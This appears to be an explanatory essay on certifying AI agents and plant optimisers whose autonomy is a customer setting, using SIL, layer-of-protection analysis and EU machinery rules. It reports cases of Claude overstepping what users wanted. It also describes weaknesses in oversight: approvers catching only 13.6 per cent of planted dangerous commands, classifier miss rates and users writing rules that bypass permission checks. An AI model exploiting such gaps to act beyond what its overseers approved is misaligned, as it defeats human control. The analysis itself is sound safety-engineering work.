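# Certifying AI systems whose level of autonomy is a customer setting

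## What is being certified when autonomy is a setting?

An autonomy setting lets a customer change which actions an AI system takes without a person's approval. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI system that investigates and repairs faults in services on Microsoft's cloud, has one. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) In an example from *Run modes*, part of the product's documentation, the agent finds that an application is slow because it is using too much memory. In Review mode, the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards.

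The software is the same in either mode and may be just as likely to pick the wrong repair, but the consequences differ. In Review mode, an administrator who knows that the application is halfway through a payroll run can press Deny, whereas in Autonomous mode the payroll run fails. One product therefore has several risk profiles, which makes it awkward to certify. An assessor examines it before the sale, but the customer chooses the mode afterward, can choose differently for each task, and can change the choice later. Microsoft itself recommends changing modes. It advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch the cases that consistently won approval to Autonomous.

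Makers have many names for their settings (Review, advisory, auto, closed loop), but three terms cover them. In the approval setting, the system proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves it. In the supervised setting, it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In the unsupervised setting, it acts on its own, and the argument for its safety does not rely on a person to catch its errors, even if someone is in the room.

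### Products with an autonomy setting

Customers of the Azure agent set the mode separately for each incident response plan (a standing instruction for one type of incident) and each scheduled task. Separate permissions determine which resources the agent can reach. Microsoft lists Review as the default for the agent as a whole but Autonomous as the default for response plans and tasks. In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent still sends emails, posts to chat and queries outside data sources on its own reasoning unless the customer adds further controls. The level of autonomy therefore varies within the product by type of action, and an agent in Review mode needs approval for a restart but can send an email unsupervised. The mode also governs a wide range of actions, since according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the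 agent can run anything that a person could run through Azure's command-line tool.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and by default blocks actions such as production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. The bypassPermissions mode drops nearly every check, and Anthropic tells customers to use it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

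The mode changes both what the model proposes and what happens to the proposal. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so the modes are partly a gate placed after the model. But auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An assessor who has tested the model's proposals in Manual mode has therefore not quite tested the ones it will make in auto mode.

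Several parties can change Claude Code's autonomy setting. The user can change it during a session with a keyboard shortcut, and switching to auto mode this way brings up no confirmation prompt. An administrator can block auto mode or bypassPermissions for a whole organisation. A settings file inside a project cannot turn on either of those modes, but it can select others. A downloaded project can therefore still raise the agent's autonomy, for example by starting sessions in acceptEdits mode, in which the agent edits files in its working directory without asking. Anthropic can also change the setting. When it launched auto mode, developers had to enable it with a special command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By November 2026 auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, so a customer who had never touched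 the setting could find it changed after an update.

In refineries, chemical works and power stations, the comparable product is an optimiser, software that works out better setpoints, the target temperatures, flows and pressures that the plant's controllers try to hold. Some products stay in the approval setting by design. In July, Emerson (2026), which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five AI agents that watch the plant and recommend actions but act only with human approval. Imubit, which sells learned controllers to refineries, instead tells plants that they can start in advisory mode and move to closed loop as trust builds. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes the same gradual rollout.

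In advisory mode, the recommended setpoint appears on a screen and an operator types it in or ignores it. In closed loop, the controller writes it to the plant's existing control system, and operators can take over at any time, as Buenemann explains for Imubit's product in *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*. Operators can switch a controller on or off, but plant engineers set the limits within which it may write. Imubit's *Operational excellence in oil and gas* describes the emergency shutdown equipment as independent of the optimiser. Yokogawa took a similar route at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where its AI agents control the unit that strips acid gases. According to a press release on Medianet (2025), Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system to preserve the plant's own safety functions. These are all vendors' accounts, and whether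 the limits and shutdowns are good enough for closed-loop operation depends on the plant.

Cars have had selectable automation for longer, and the industry has a standard vocabulary for it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road that a typical driver could manage). One car can offer several levels. In SAE's example, a single system provides adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, largely on shared hardware and software. The driver chooses which feature to engage, but the manufacturer has already decided what each one does, under what conditions, and what the driver is expected to do meanwhile. Changing the setting can itself be dangerous, so a Level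 4 feature in the middle of a tight bend, or in a convoy with small gaps, may delay returning control until the driver can safely take it.

### Hazards, safety functions and safety cases

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep equipment from hurting people. Most of its vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard. An imaginary steam-heated distillation column, with an optimiser that recommends or writes the steam setpoint, can illustrate all of the vocabulary.

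A hazard is a potential source of harm, here flammable vapour under pressure. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, for instance a rupture expected once in ten thousand years that could kill two people. The safe state is the condition in which the hazard can no longer cause harm, which here means that the steam is off and the column is depressurised. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to its safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard threatens. On this column, a pressure sensor, a small dedicated computer and a valve shut off the steam and vent the column when the pressure passes a limit. A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act.

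A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable that shutdown must be. There are four levels, and each allows roughly a tenth of the dangerous failures allowed by the level below. A SIL applies to a safety function as a whole rather than to its individual parts. When makers advertise a valve as "SIL 2", they mean only that it is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, and a plant can still build a poor function out of good valves.

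Safety functions can fail randomly or systematically. A random failure comes from hardware wearing out at an unpredictable moment, as when the valve's spring corrodes and the valve does not close. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from the records of many similar valves, and can fit a second valve as a backup. A systematic failure comes from an error in design or specification, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If an engineer sets the shutdown limit at 20 bar on a column that can stand only 15, a second valve with the same limit will not help. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and standards mainly require discipline in how people specify, write and check it. The optimiser contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. If it makes an error on an unusual feedstock once, it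 will probably make the same error on that feedstock again.

A machine's hazards depend on where and how people use it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that assists residents in a retirement home. It may be physically identical to one in a factory, but the hazards and remedies differ. Changing an autonomy setting can also change the hazards, even if the machine stays where it is. In the approval setting, an operator can reject an absurdly high steam setpoint before it takes effect. In closed loop, the setpoint goes directly to the controller, and demands on the shutdown may become more frequent. McDermid and colleagues also note that a conventional failure such as lost communication may be harder to deal with when no humans are present. If the optimiser's data link freezes in advisory mode, the operator sees stale advice,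 but in closed loop at night, the last setpoint may stay in force for hours.

A safety case gathers all this into an argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adopts a widely cited definition from a British defence standard, which is, in short, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated environment. For the column in closed loop, the claim might be that no setpoint written by the optimiser can rupture the column. The supporting argument would be that the shutdown acts before the pressure becomes dangerous, whatever the optimiser writes, and that the shutdown and the optimiser share no parts. The evidence would include a calculation of how fast the pressure can rise, test records for the valve, and drawings that show the separate wiring. In the approval setting, the plant might argue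 instead that operators reject bad setpoints, and it would then need evidence about operators, such as how many planted errors they caught on a night shift.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own. Regulators began setting safety goals instead of prescribing measures, and left companies to show how they met those goals. However, a review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed that a safety case can become mere paperwork, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Safety cases do have one clear advantage for a product with an autonomy setting, which is that the claim names a use and an environment. If a customer changes how the system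 operates, it is clear that the claim no longer covers it.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have ranked automation by degree for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would behave at each level. At Level 1, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At Level 5, the agent delivers the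 finished report, and the user has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

The three settings match these scales imperfectly.

| Setting | Nearest level in SAE International | Nearest level in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | Level 1 (operator) or Level 4 (approver) |
| Supervised | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 2 (collaborator), partly Level 3 (consultant) |
| Unsupervised | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 5 (observer) |

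The approval setting has no equivalent in driving, because nobody could approve each turn of the wheel. Level 3 in J3016 fits none of the rows, because the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. On the scale for agents, approval appears near both ends. A Level 1 agent needs approval for anything it suggests, while a Level 4 agent needs it only for consequential actions and for obstacles it cannot clear alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level that matches the approval setting, but its next level, autonomous execution within bounded authority, covers both supervised and unsupervised operation.

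SAE International's levels for cars describe a division of labour and do not rank features by merit. SAE says it is wrong to call a feature unsafe because of its level, though it is natural to read a higher level as more dangerous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* comes close to that reading because it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and asks for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Car buyers may not distinguish a feature's level from its merit or safety. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that people consider the levels when choosing a car, and that what the scheme covers does not match what its various users need.

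SAE International's position is reasonable because a level records who is supposed to do what, not how much damage the system could do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous and nearly harmless. Claude Code's dontAsk mode never waits for a person because it blocks every action that would otherwise need a person's approval. The agent works alone, but within a narrower operating envelope (the set of conditions and actions within which the system may work).

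A level also records the person's intended role rather than what the person does. Under J3016, a driver who has fallen asleep with a Level 3 feature engaged is still the "fallback-ready user". Approval requirements have the same weakness, since Feng and colleagues worry that users will rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. They observe that an agent which needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous carries about the same risk as one which needs none. They also acknowledge that users could introduce errors by intervening when the material is too complex for them to follow. An approval that arrives an hour late can also prolong the fault that the agent proposed to repair.

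If nothing else changes, though, removing a person who does catch errors will usually raise the risk. Little else changes when a customer changes the autonomy setting on an installed product, so it is reasonable to start by presuming that the more autonomous setting is riskier, much more so than when comparing two different products. The presumption still needs to be checked for each hazard.

### What a certificate attests

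A certificate covers less than a safety case. It records an assessor's finding that a particular version of a product meets named requirements, provided that the customer respects certain conditions of use. A certificate for the column's pressure sensor would cover the maker's failure-rate figures and the quality of its development process. The plant would still have to decide whether pressure is the right thing to measure, where to set the limit and how often to test the shutdown. It would also have to make sure that nobody has left the shutdown on bypass (the deliberate and temporary disabling of a safety function).

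Unless the certificate mentions the autonomy setting, the setting ends up on the customer's side of that line. An assessor could certify only one setting and make it a condition of use, or could assess every setting separately. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", issued by an independent body, that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. Any change to the specification or the environment could invalidate the certificate, but renewal would be faster for minor updates. This faster renewal would be used often, since the documentation of Claude Code's permission modes alone mentions changes in more than a dozen releases.

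Certifying a maximum level of autonomy is convenient for customers, who could then lower the setting without asking anyone. But the certificate would cover how independently the agent behaves, not whether it is safe. It would also protect people only if every lower setting is at least as safe as the maximum, which needs to be checked.

The test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning a level has a related limitation, which is that it measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as Level 5; if not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. With a threshold of 90 per cent, an agent could earn Level 5 and do serious damage in the remaining tenth of its tasks. For the column, an assessor would want to know what the optimiser writes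 when it is wrong, and whether the steam valve closes in time.

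## How much more protection is needed when human approval is switched off?

Suppose an approver catches nine in ten of an AI system's dangerous proposals. Switching approval off then lets ten times as many reach the equipment, so the next safeguard must fail one-tenth as often to keep the risk the same. If the approver catches only one in ten, switching approval off changes very little. The process industries have a standard method for this calculation, and a conventional figure for how much risk reduction a person may be credited with. The method suits an autonomy setting well, but the figure is much harder to defend.

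### SIL bands and demand modes

The next safeguard is often an automatic trip, like the shutdown on the distillation column. Engineers measure its dependability in one of two ways, depending on how often it has to act. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Below that, the trip is in low-demand mode, and engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the trip fails when it is required to act. A PFD of 0.005 means one failure in 200 demands. At one demand a year or more, the trip is in high-demand mode. A safety function that runs all the time as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. For both of these modes, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Each SIL corresponds to a range of PFD values and a range of PFH values.

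| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 in a million |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. At that rate, a trip at the weak end of SIL 3 fails to prevent about one accident every thousand years on either measure.

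Moving up a level takes more than a better number. Lundteigen points out that PFD and PFH leave out some kinds of failure, and that a higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for hardware, software, tools and working procedures. SIL 4 is close to a practical ceiling. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the process industries' version of IEC 61508, told plants to avoid depending on a single SIL 4 function wherever they reasonably could. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints that edition, which a later one has since replaced.)

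### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed, follows an accident from its cause through each safeguard that could stop it. The calculation is one line of multiplication:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of the first layer × PFD of the second layer × …

If a control valve sticks once a year, and a trip with a PFD of 0.01 and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.1 both guard the vessel, the vessel bursts once in a thousand years. Engineers usually work backwards, dividing the accident frequency they can tolerate by the frequency of demands to get the PFD that the trip must achieve.

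Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), formed after the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in 2005, explains how to apply the method to fuel tanks. In its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the analyst repeats the multiplication for every initiating event and adds up the results. When the initiating event is a human error, its frequency is the number of times a year someone does the task multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. A weekly task with a 1 per cent error rate gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year, or about one every two years. The same calculation works for an AI system that makes a decision every week.

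The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another. PSLG therefore requires each layer to be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. A level alarm that relies on the gauge that caused the overfill fails this requirement, however good the alarm is. Each layer must also be able to prevent the accident by itself, which means detecting the danger, deciding what to do and doing it in time. And the plant must be able to audit the layer, if possible with a realistic test. *LOPA: Friend or Foe*, a paper in an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium series, warns that the method looks so simple that people without much training attempt it and wrongly conclude that they have shown enough risk reduction.

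### The conventional credit for a person

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on demand. It accepts that 0.01 may be possible, but only where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. PSLG is stricter. It allows an ordinary alarm and its operator a PFD no lower than 0.1, and anyone who claims better must treat the whole arrangement as a safety function and prove that all of it, including the human part, meets the standard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, sets the same threshold, a tenfold reduction in risk. Above that threshold, HSE's general guidance allows for safety alarms at SIL 1 or SIL 2, while PSLG holds that no function that includes an operator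 can reach SIL 2.

Even the factor of ten applies only if the operator has enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. PSLG asks analysts to allow for the newest operator and for experienced operators who have never seen this particular alarm. In one of its examples, a company timed its own emergency exercises and allowed ten minutes for every tank. The alarm must also stand out from all the others, and an operator must always be there to hear it. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites industry guidance that the response should be written down and be "simple, obvious and invariant".

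Independence is the hardest condition to meet. According to slides from HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, the regulator would refuse the credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, acted through a valve that another layer also used, or had other demands on their time. The last condition would rule out many operators. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) observes that other tasks are almost always under way when an alarm sounds in a chemical plant.

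Approving an AI system's proposals differs from answering an alarm. An alarm is rare, usually means trouble, and has a response the operator knows in advance. Proposals are routine and usually fine, but the operator has to judge each one afresh. The approver and the optimiser may also be relying on the same faulty thermometer. In PSLG's scheme, approval looks more like a cross-check, whose credit depends on what the person checks and how independently. PSLG also tells analysts to look out for operators who rely on an "assist" function to tell them when to act. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to give a machine's suggestions more weight than one's own checking would justify.

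### A reactor with a learned optimiser

An imaginary chemical reactor can show how much difference the credit makes. The reaction gives off heat, and if the temperature climbs too far, the reaction runs away and bursts the vessel. A learned optimiser proposes a new temperature setpoint about once a week, and about one proposal in a hundred is hazardous, or about 0.5 a year. How much operating experience a plant would need before it could rely on that error rate is a separate problem. If the reactor gets too hot, a trip shuts off the feed and turns on full cooling. The tolerable rate is one burst vessel in 10,000 years, the figure that, according to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often uses for the loss of a main safety function.

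| Setting | Share of errors that people catch | Demands on the trip per year | What the trip must achieve | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 9 in 10 | 0.05 | PFD of 0.002 | 2 |
| Supervised | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | PFD of 0.0004 | 3 |
| Unsupervised | None | 0.5 | PFD of 0.0002 | 3 |
| Unsupervised, 20 times as many decisions | None | 10 | 1.1 dangerous failures per 100 million hours | 3 |

In the approval setting, the operator is conventionally assumed to miss one hazardous proposal in ten. That leaves 0.05 demands a year on the trip, or one every twenty years. Dividing the tolerable 0.0001 accidents a year by 0.05 gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band.

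This example assumes that the watcher in the supervised setting catches half of the bad setpoints. A watcher can be expected to do worse than an approver, because a proposal waits for the approver, while the watcher has to notice, understand and reverse a setpoint that is already heating the reactor before the temperature gets out of control. If that takes ten minutes and there are only eight, the watcher provides no protection. Drivers who have to take back control from an automated car go through the same steps in far less time.

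With human approval switched off, the trip needs a PFD of 0.0002, ten times better than in the approval setting. If the plant adds a relief valve with a PFD of 0.1 that is independent of the trip, the valve takes the approver's place in the multiplication and the trip can stay at 0.002. A better optimiser would also help, but IEC 61511 limits how much credit it can get. Unless a control system's makers built it to the standard, nobody may assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If the optimiser counts as part of the control system and is assigned the lowest failure rate allowed, the unsupervised reactor needs a PFD of about 0.0011, just inside SIL 2.

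The last row of the table follows a different rule, which limits how often the trip breaks rather than its PFD. An optimiser that no longer waits for approval can make decisions more often. At twenty times the original rate, with the same error rate per decision, it places ten demands a year on the trip. A PFD is an average over the time that a broken trip sits unnoticed between tests, but with a hazardous setpoint every five weeks or so, the next demand after the trip breaks soon causes an accident. Accidents therefore cannot happen more often than the trip breaks. A limit of one failure in 10,000 years is about 1.1 in 100 million hours, which is SIL 3. Dividing 0.0001 by 10 would wrongly require a PFD of 0.00001, at the far edge of SIL 4. For the same reason, IEC 61511 does not let designers bring the demand rate into the calculation when they use the per-hour bands.

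That is only just SIL 3. If the plant would tolerate one accident in 12,000 years instead of 10,000, the trip would need SIL 4. If the optimiser made twenty times as many proposals, keeping the approver would not get the trip back to SIL 2. An approver who still caught nine in ten would leave one demand a year, which is on the border between the two modes, and the trip would need SIL 3 by either measure. The approver would also have to read about a thousand proposals a year instead of fifty. PSLG warns about this kind of change with fuel tanks. A site may start filling a tank more often for commercial reasons, and the people who manage changes may never notice that the safety calculation depended on how often it was filled.

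The results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. Lundteigen reports that the limit for individual hazardous events, such as overpressure followed by a fire, is typically ten times stricter than one in 10,000 years. With that limit, the trip needs SIL 3 in the approval setting and SIL 4 in the other two. At many process plants, needing SIL 4 would be a reason to redesign the reactor. The example also assumes that the optimiser is the only source of danger. If a cooling pump also fails once in ten years, the trip needs SIL 3 even with the approver in place. Switching approval off then makes the required PFD four times stricter without changing the SIL, so the difference would not show up in a comparison of SILs alone.

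### How many errors do approvers catch?

The reactor's trip can stay at SIL 2 only if the approver catches at least 80 per cent of the hazardous proposals. The conventional credit assumes 90 per cent, which is only 10 percentage points above that minimum. An approver who catches half provides no more protection than the watcher in the table, and the trip then needs a PFD of 0.0004, which is SIL 3.

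The best recent figures on approval come from programming. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates are weak evidence about safety, because most prompts concern harmless commands. A perfect approver on the imaginary reactor would accept 99 per cent of the optimiser's proposals, since only one in a hundred is hazardous. Measuring how many errors approvers catch requires deliberately planting errors among the proposals they review.

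Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Just 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

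The reactor's trip needs a PFD of 0.00023 with an approver who catches 13.6 per cent, and 0.0002 with no approver. Switching approval off would then hardly change the protection needed, because the plant would need a SIL 3 trip in either case.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent directly to a control room. The testers were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs, and had nothing to lose if it broke. A shift operator who works a hundred metres from the reactor may well look harder. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, and the result supported that decision. But operators could also do worse than the testers, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a setpoint that is six degrees too high for this week's catalyst may look ordinary. The experiment does not give a catch rate for process operators, but it is reason enough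 to require a plant that claims 90 per cent to demonstrate it.

Anthropic's analysis of real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The sample also excludes all unflagged sessions.

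The experiment also allows a rough check of LOPA's assumption that layers of protection fail independently. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their overall rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of those, but they refused only 6, perhaps because the same commands look harmless to both. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that 100 commands would get past both reviewers, and 110 did. The gap is small here because the testers caught so few commands overall, but it could matter a lot for two good reviewers that tend to miss the same commands.

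Users can also weaken the approval layer themselves while the product officially stays in its approval setting. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks bypassed. Users also seem to trust the agent more as they use it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users give it even more freedom. A safety case that gives an approver credit for nine in ten would need a way to check that the approver is still being asked.

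### Can better prompts restore the credit?

A defender of approval could reply that the testers failed because the prompts were bad, since people stop reading carefully after dozens of identical dialogue boxes. The remedy would be to ask less often, and only about things that deserve thought. Some of Anthropic's figures support this. Users who reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently engage with plans, but many of those rejections may be about taste or a misunderstood request rather than danger, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

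Asking for approval less often does not seem to be enough alone. Testers who were still early in their sessions caught about 17 per cent of the planted commands, which was roughly three times the rate of tired testers but still far below 90 per cent. If the defender is right, most of the improvement has to come from what the prompt shows and how much it stands out.

One way to do both is to filter the proposals and send only the suspicious ones to a person. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does something like this by hand, using auto mode for all his own coding but going back to reviewing each action when the work touches other teams. On the reactor, the filter might pass small temperature changes and stop the optimiser whenever it proposes something unusual. The prompt would then be much more like an alarm, because it would be rare and usually worth attention.

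The operator can reject only the proposals that the filter flags. If the filter flags 90 per cent of the hazardous proposals and the operator rejects 90 per cent of those, together they stop 81 per cent, which is barely enough to keep the trip at SIL 2. Anthropic's own classifier, in the version it described in March, missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. At 17 per cent, the filter and the same operator would together stop about 75 per cent of hazardous proposals, which would put the trip back at SIL 3. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. That mistake may matter less on a reactor, because a runaway is unacceptable even if someone has agreed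 to it.

Anthropic does not regard the classifier as a replacement for careful review where the stakes are high. In the August article that reported the testers' 13.6 per cent, it still recommended that people review Claude's changes to critical production systems themselves. That recommendation is compatible with the testers' result if careful reviewers are much better than average ones, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it.

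A plant that wants the conventional credit could measure how often its operators catch errors. PSLG asks for the people in a protective layer to be tested much as a valve is functionally tested, and the obvious test for an approver is a planted error. If a site's operators caught 29 planted errors in a row, the plant could claim a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At one planted error a month, that would take almost two and a half years. A simulator would be quicker, but operators who know they are in a simulator are probably more careful than they are on a night shift.

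## How do machinery rules treat modes that need different protection?

Milling machines and industrial robots have long had settings that change how much protection people need. In automatic mode, a milling machine runs at full speed behind closed guards. In setting mode, an operator may open the guards to line up a workpiece, but the machine moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a switch. Each mode has protection suited to what the machine may do in it. A plant that switches approval off similarly needs protection suited to that setting, because a trip that was good enough when combined with a careful approver may not be enough alone.

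The main legal rules on modes are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the EU adopted to replace its 2006 Machinery Directive. The Regulation covers machines with at least one powered moving part, so it applies to an industrial robot with a learned component. It does not apply to Claude Code, and cars have their own legislation, but the reasoning behind the rules is useful for both.

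### The mode selector in EU law

Annex III of the Regulation lists the safety requirements for manufacturers. Point 1.2.5 covers machines with several modes "requiring different protective measures and/or work procedures". The manufacturer must fit these machines with a mode selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode, and the selected mode must override everything except the emergency stop. A foreman who locks the selector and keeps the key therefore knows what the machine can do while the selector stays locked.

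The manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator, such as a login that opens setting mode only to trained setters.

Stricter conditions apply if the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled. Selecting that mode must do four things at once:

1. Disable all other modes.
2. Allow hazardous functions only through controls that the operator has to keep holding.
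3. Allow hazardous functions only in reduced-risk conditions, such as low speed, and prevent hazards from linked sequences, in which one movement sets off another.
4. Prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous function through the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident.

The fourth condition protects, for instance, an operator who leans in to adjust a robot's gripper and breaks the light beam that normally signals the arrival of a new part. If a manufacturer cannot meet all four conditions together, the selector must activate other protective measures that make the area safe to work in.

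When a machine runs with its guard open, the operator's continuous control partly replaces the guard. Switching off approval in an AI system instead removes the person and leaves the equipment to provide the protection. The unsupervised setting therefore resembles a machine's automatic mode, with every guard closed, and the approval setting resembles the modes in which an operator holds a switch. But an approver is a weaker safeguard than a held switch, because the machine stops if the operator faints and lets go, while an approver who has stopped paying attention may keep pressing Approve.

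### Is an autonomy setting a mode or a forbidden adjustment?

Point 1.2.1 seems to rule out autonomy settings altogether. It bars the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that "could lead to hazardous situations". The ban appears twice. The first instance follows a clause requiring the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, so it might protect only those limits. The second stands alone and covers settings in general.

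Suppose a robot arm lifts castings off a conveyor, and a learned component plans each path. In the approval setting, the operator sees the path on a screen and confirms it, while in the unsupervised setting the arm moves at once. Turning approval off changes a setting, and the arm might then hit a colleague whom the operator would have noticed, so point 1.2.1, read literally, forbids the change.

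That reading is too broad, because it would also forbid most of what point 1.2.5 allows. Switching a milling machine from automatic to setting mode lets it run with the guards open, which would be dangerous if nothing else changed. The switch is acceptable because it also limits the machine to low speed and requires the operator to hold the control. The two points are consistent if operators may choose between modes whose protection the manufacturer has already worked out, but may not make a change without the protection it requires.

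By that test, an autonomy setting can be either a mode or a forbidden adjustment, depending on how the manufacturer builds it. The setting fits the description in point 1.2.5 because confirming each path is a work procedure, and unsupervised operation may need an extra protective measure, such as a scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near. It is a mode if the arm can enter the unsupervised setting only while the scanner is working, but a forbidden adjustment if an operator can turn confirmation off while the scanner is also off.

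A setting without fixed positions is harder to justify treating as a mode. If the operator can type in the confidence score above which the arm moves without approval, there is no position to lock or label, and each value allows a different number of unapproved movements. The manufacturer would have to restrict the range to values that are safe with the protection already in place. The same problem arises with approval rules that users write themselves, as many Claude Code users do.

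Turning approval off should be judged by whether the remaining protection is good enough without the approver, which is a matter of calculation rather than legal wording. A strict assessor could object that turning it off always "could" lead to a hazardous situation, since scanners sometimes fail. But held switches and speed limits also fail sometimes, and the Regulation's general principles require manufacturers to minimise the risks they cannot eliminate. Neither point mentions approval by a person, so an assessor could still take the stricter view.

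Point 1.2.1 also adds duties for machines that are at least partly "self-evolving", if their makers intended them to work with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase about autonomy probably describes a class of products rather than an autonomy setting on one product, because the EU's AI Act uses the same words in its general definition of an AI system. It is also unclear whether a learned component that stops learning before the sale counts as self-evolving.

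Where these duties apply, they apply at every level of autonomy. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal requirement for an operating envelope. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.

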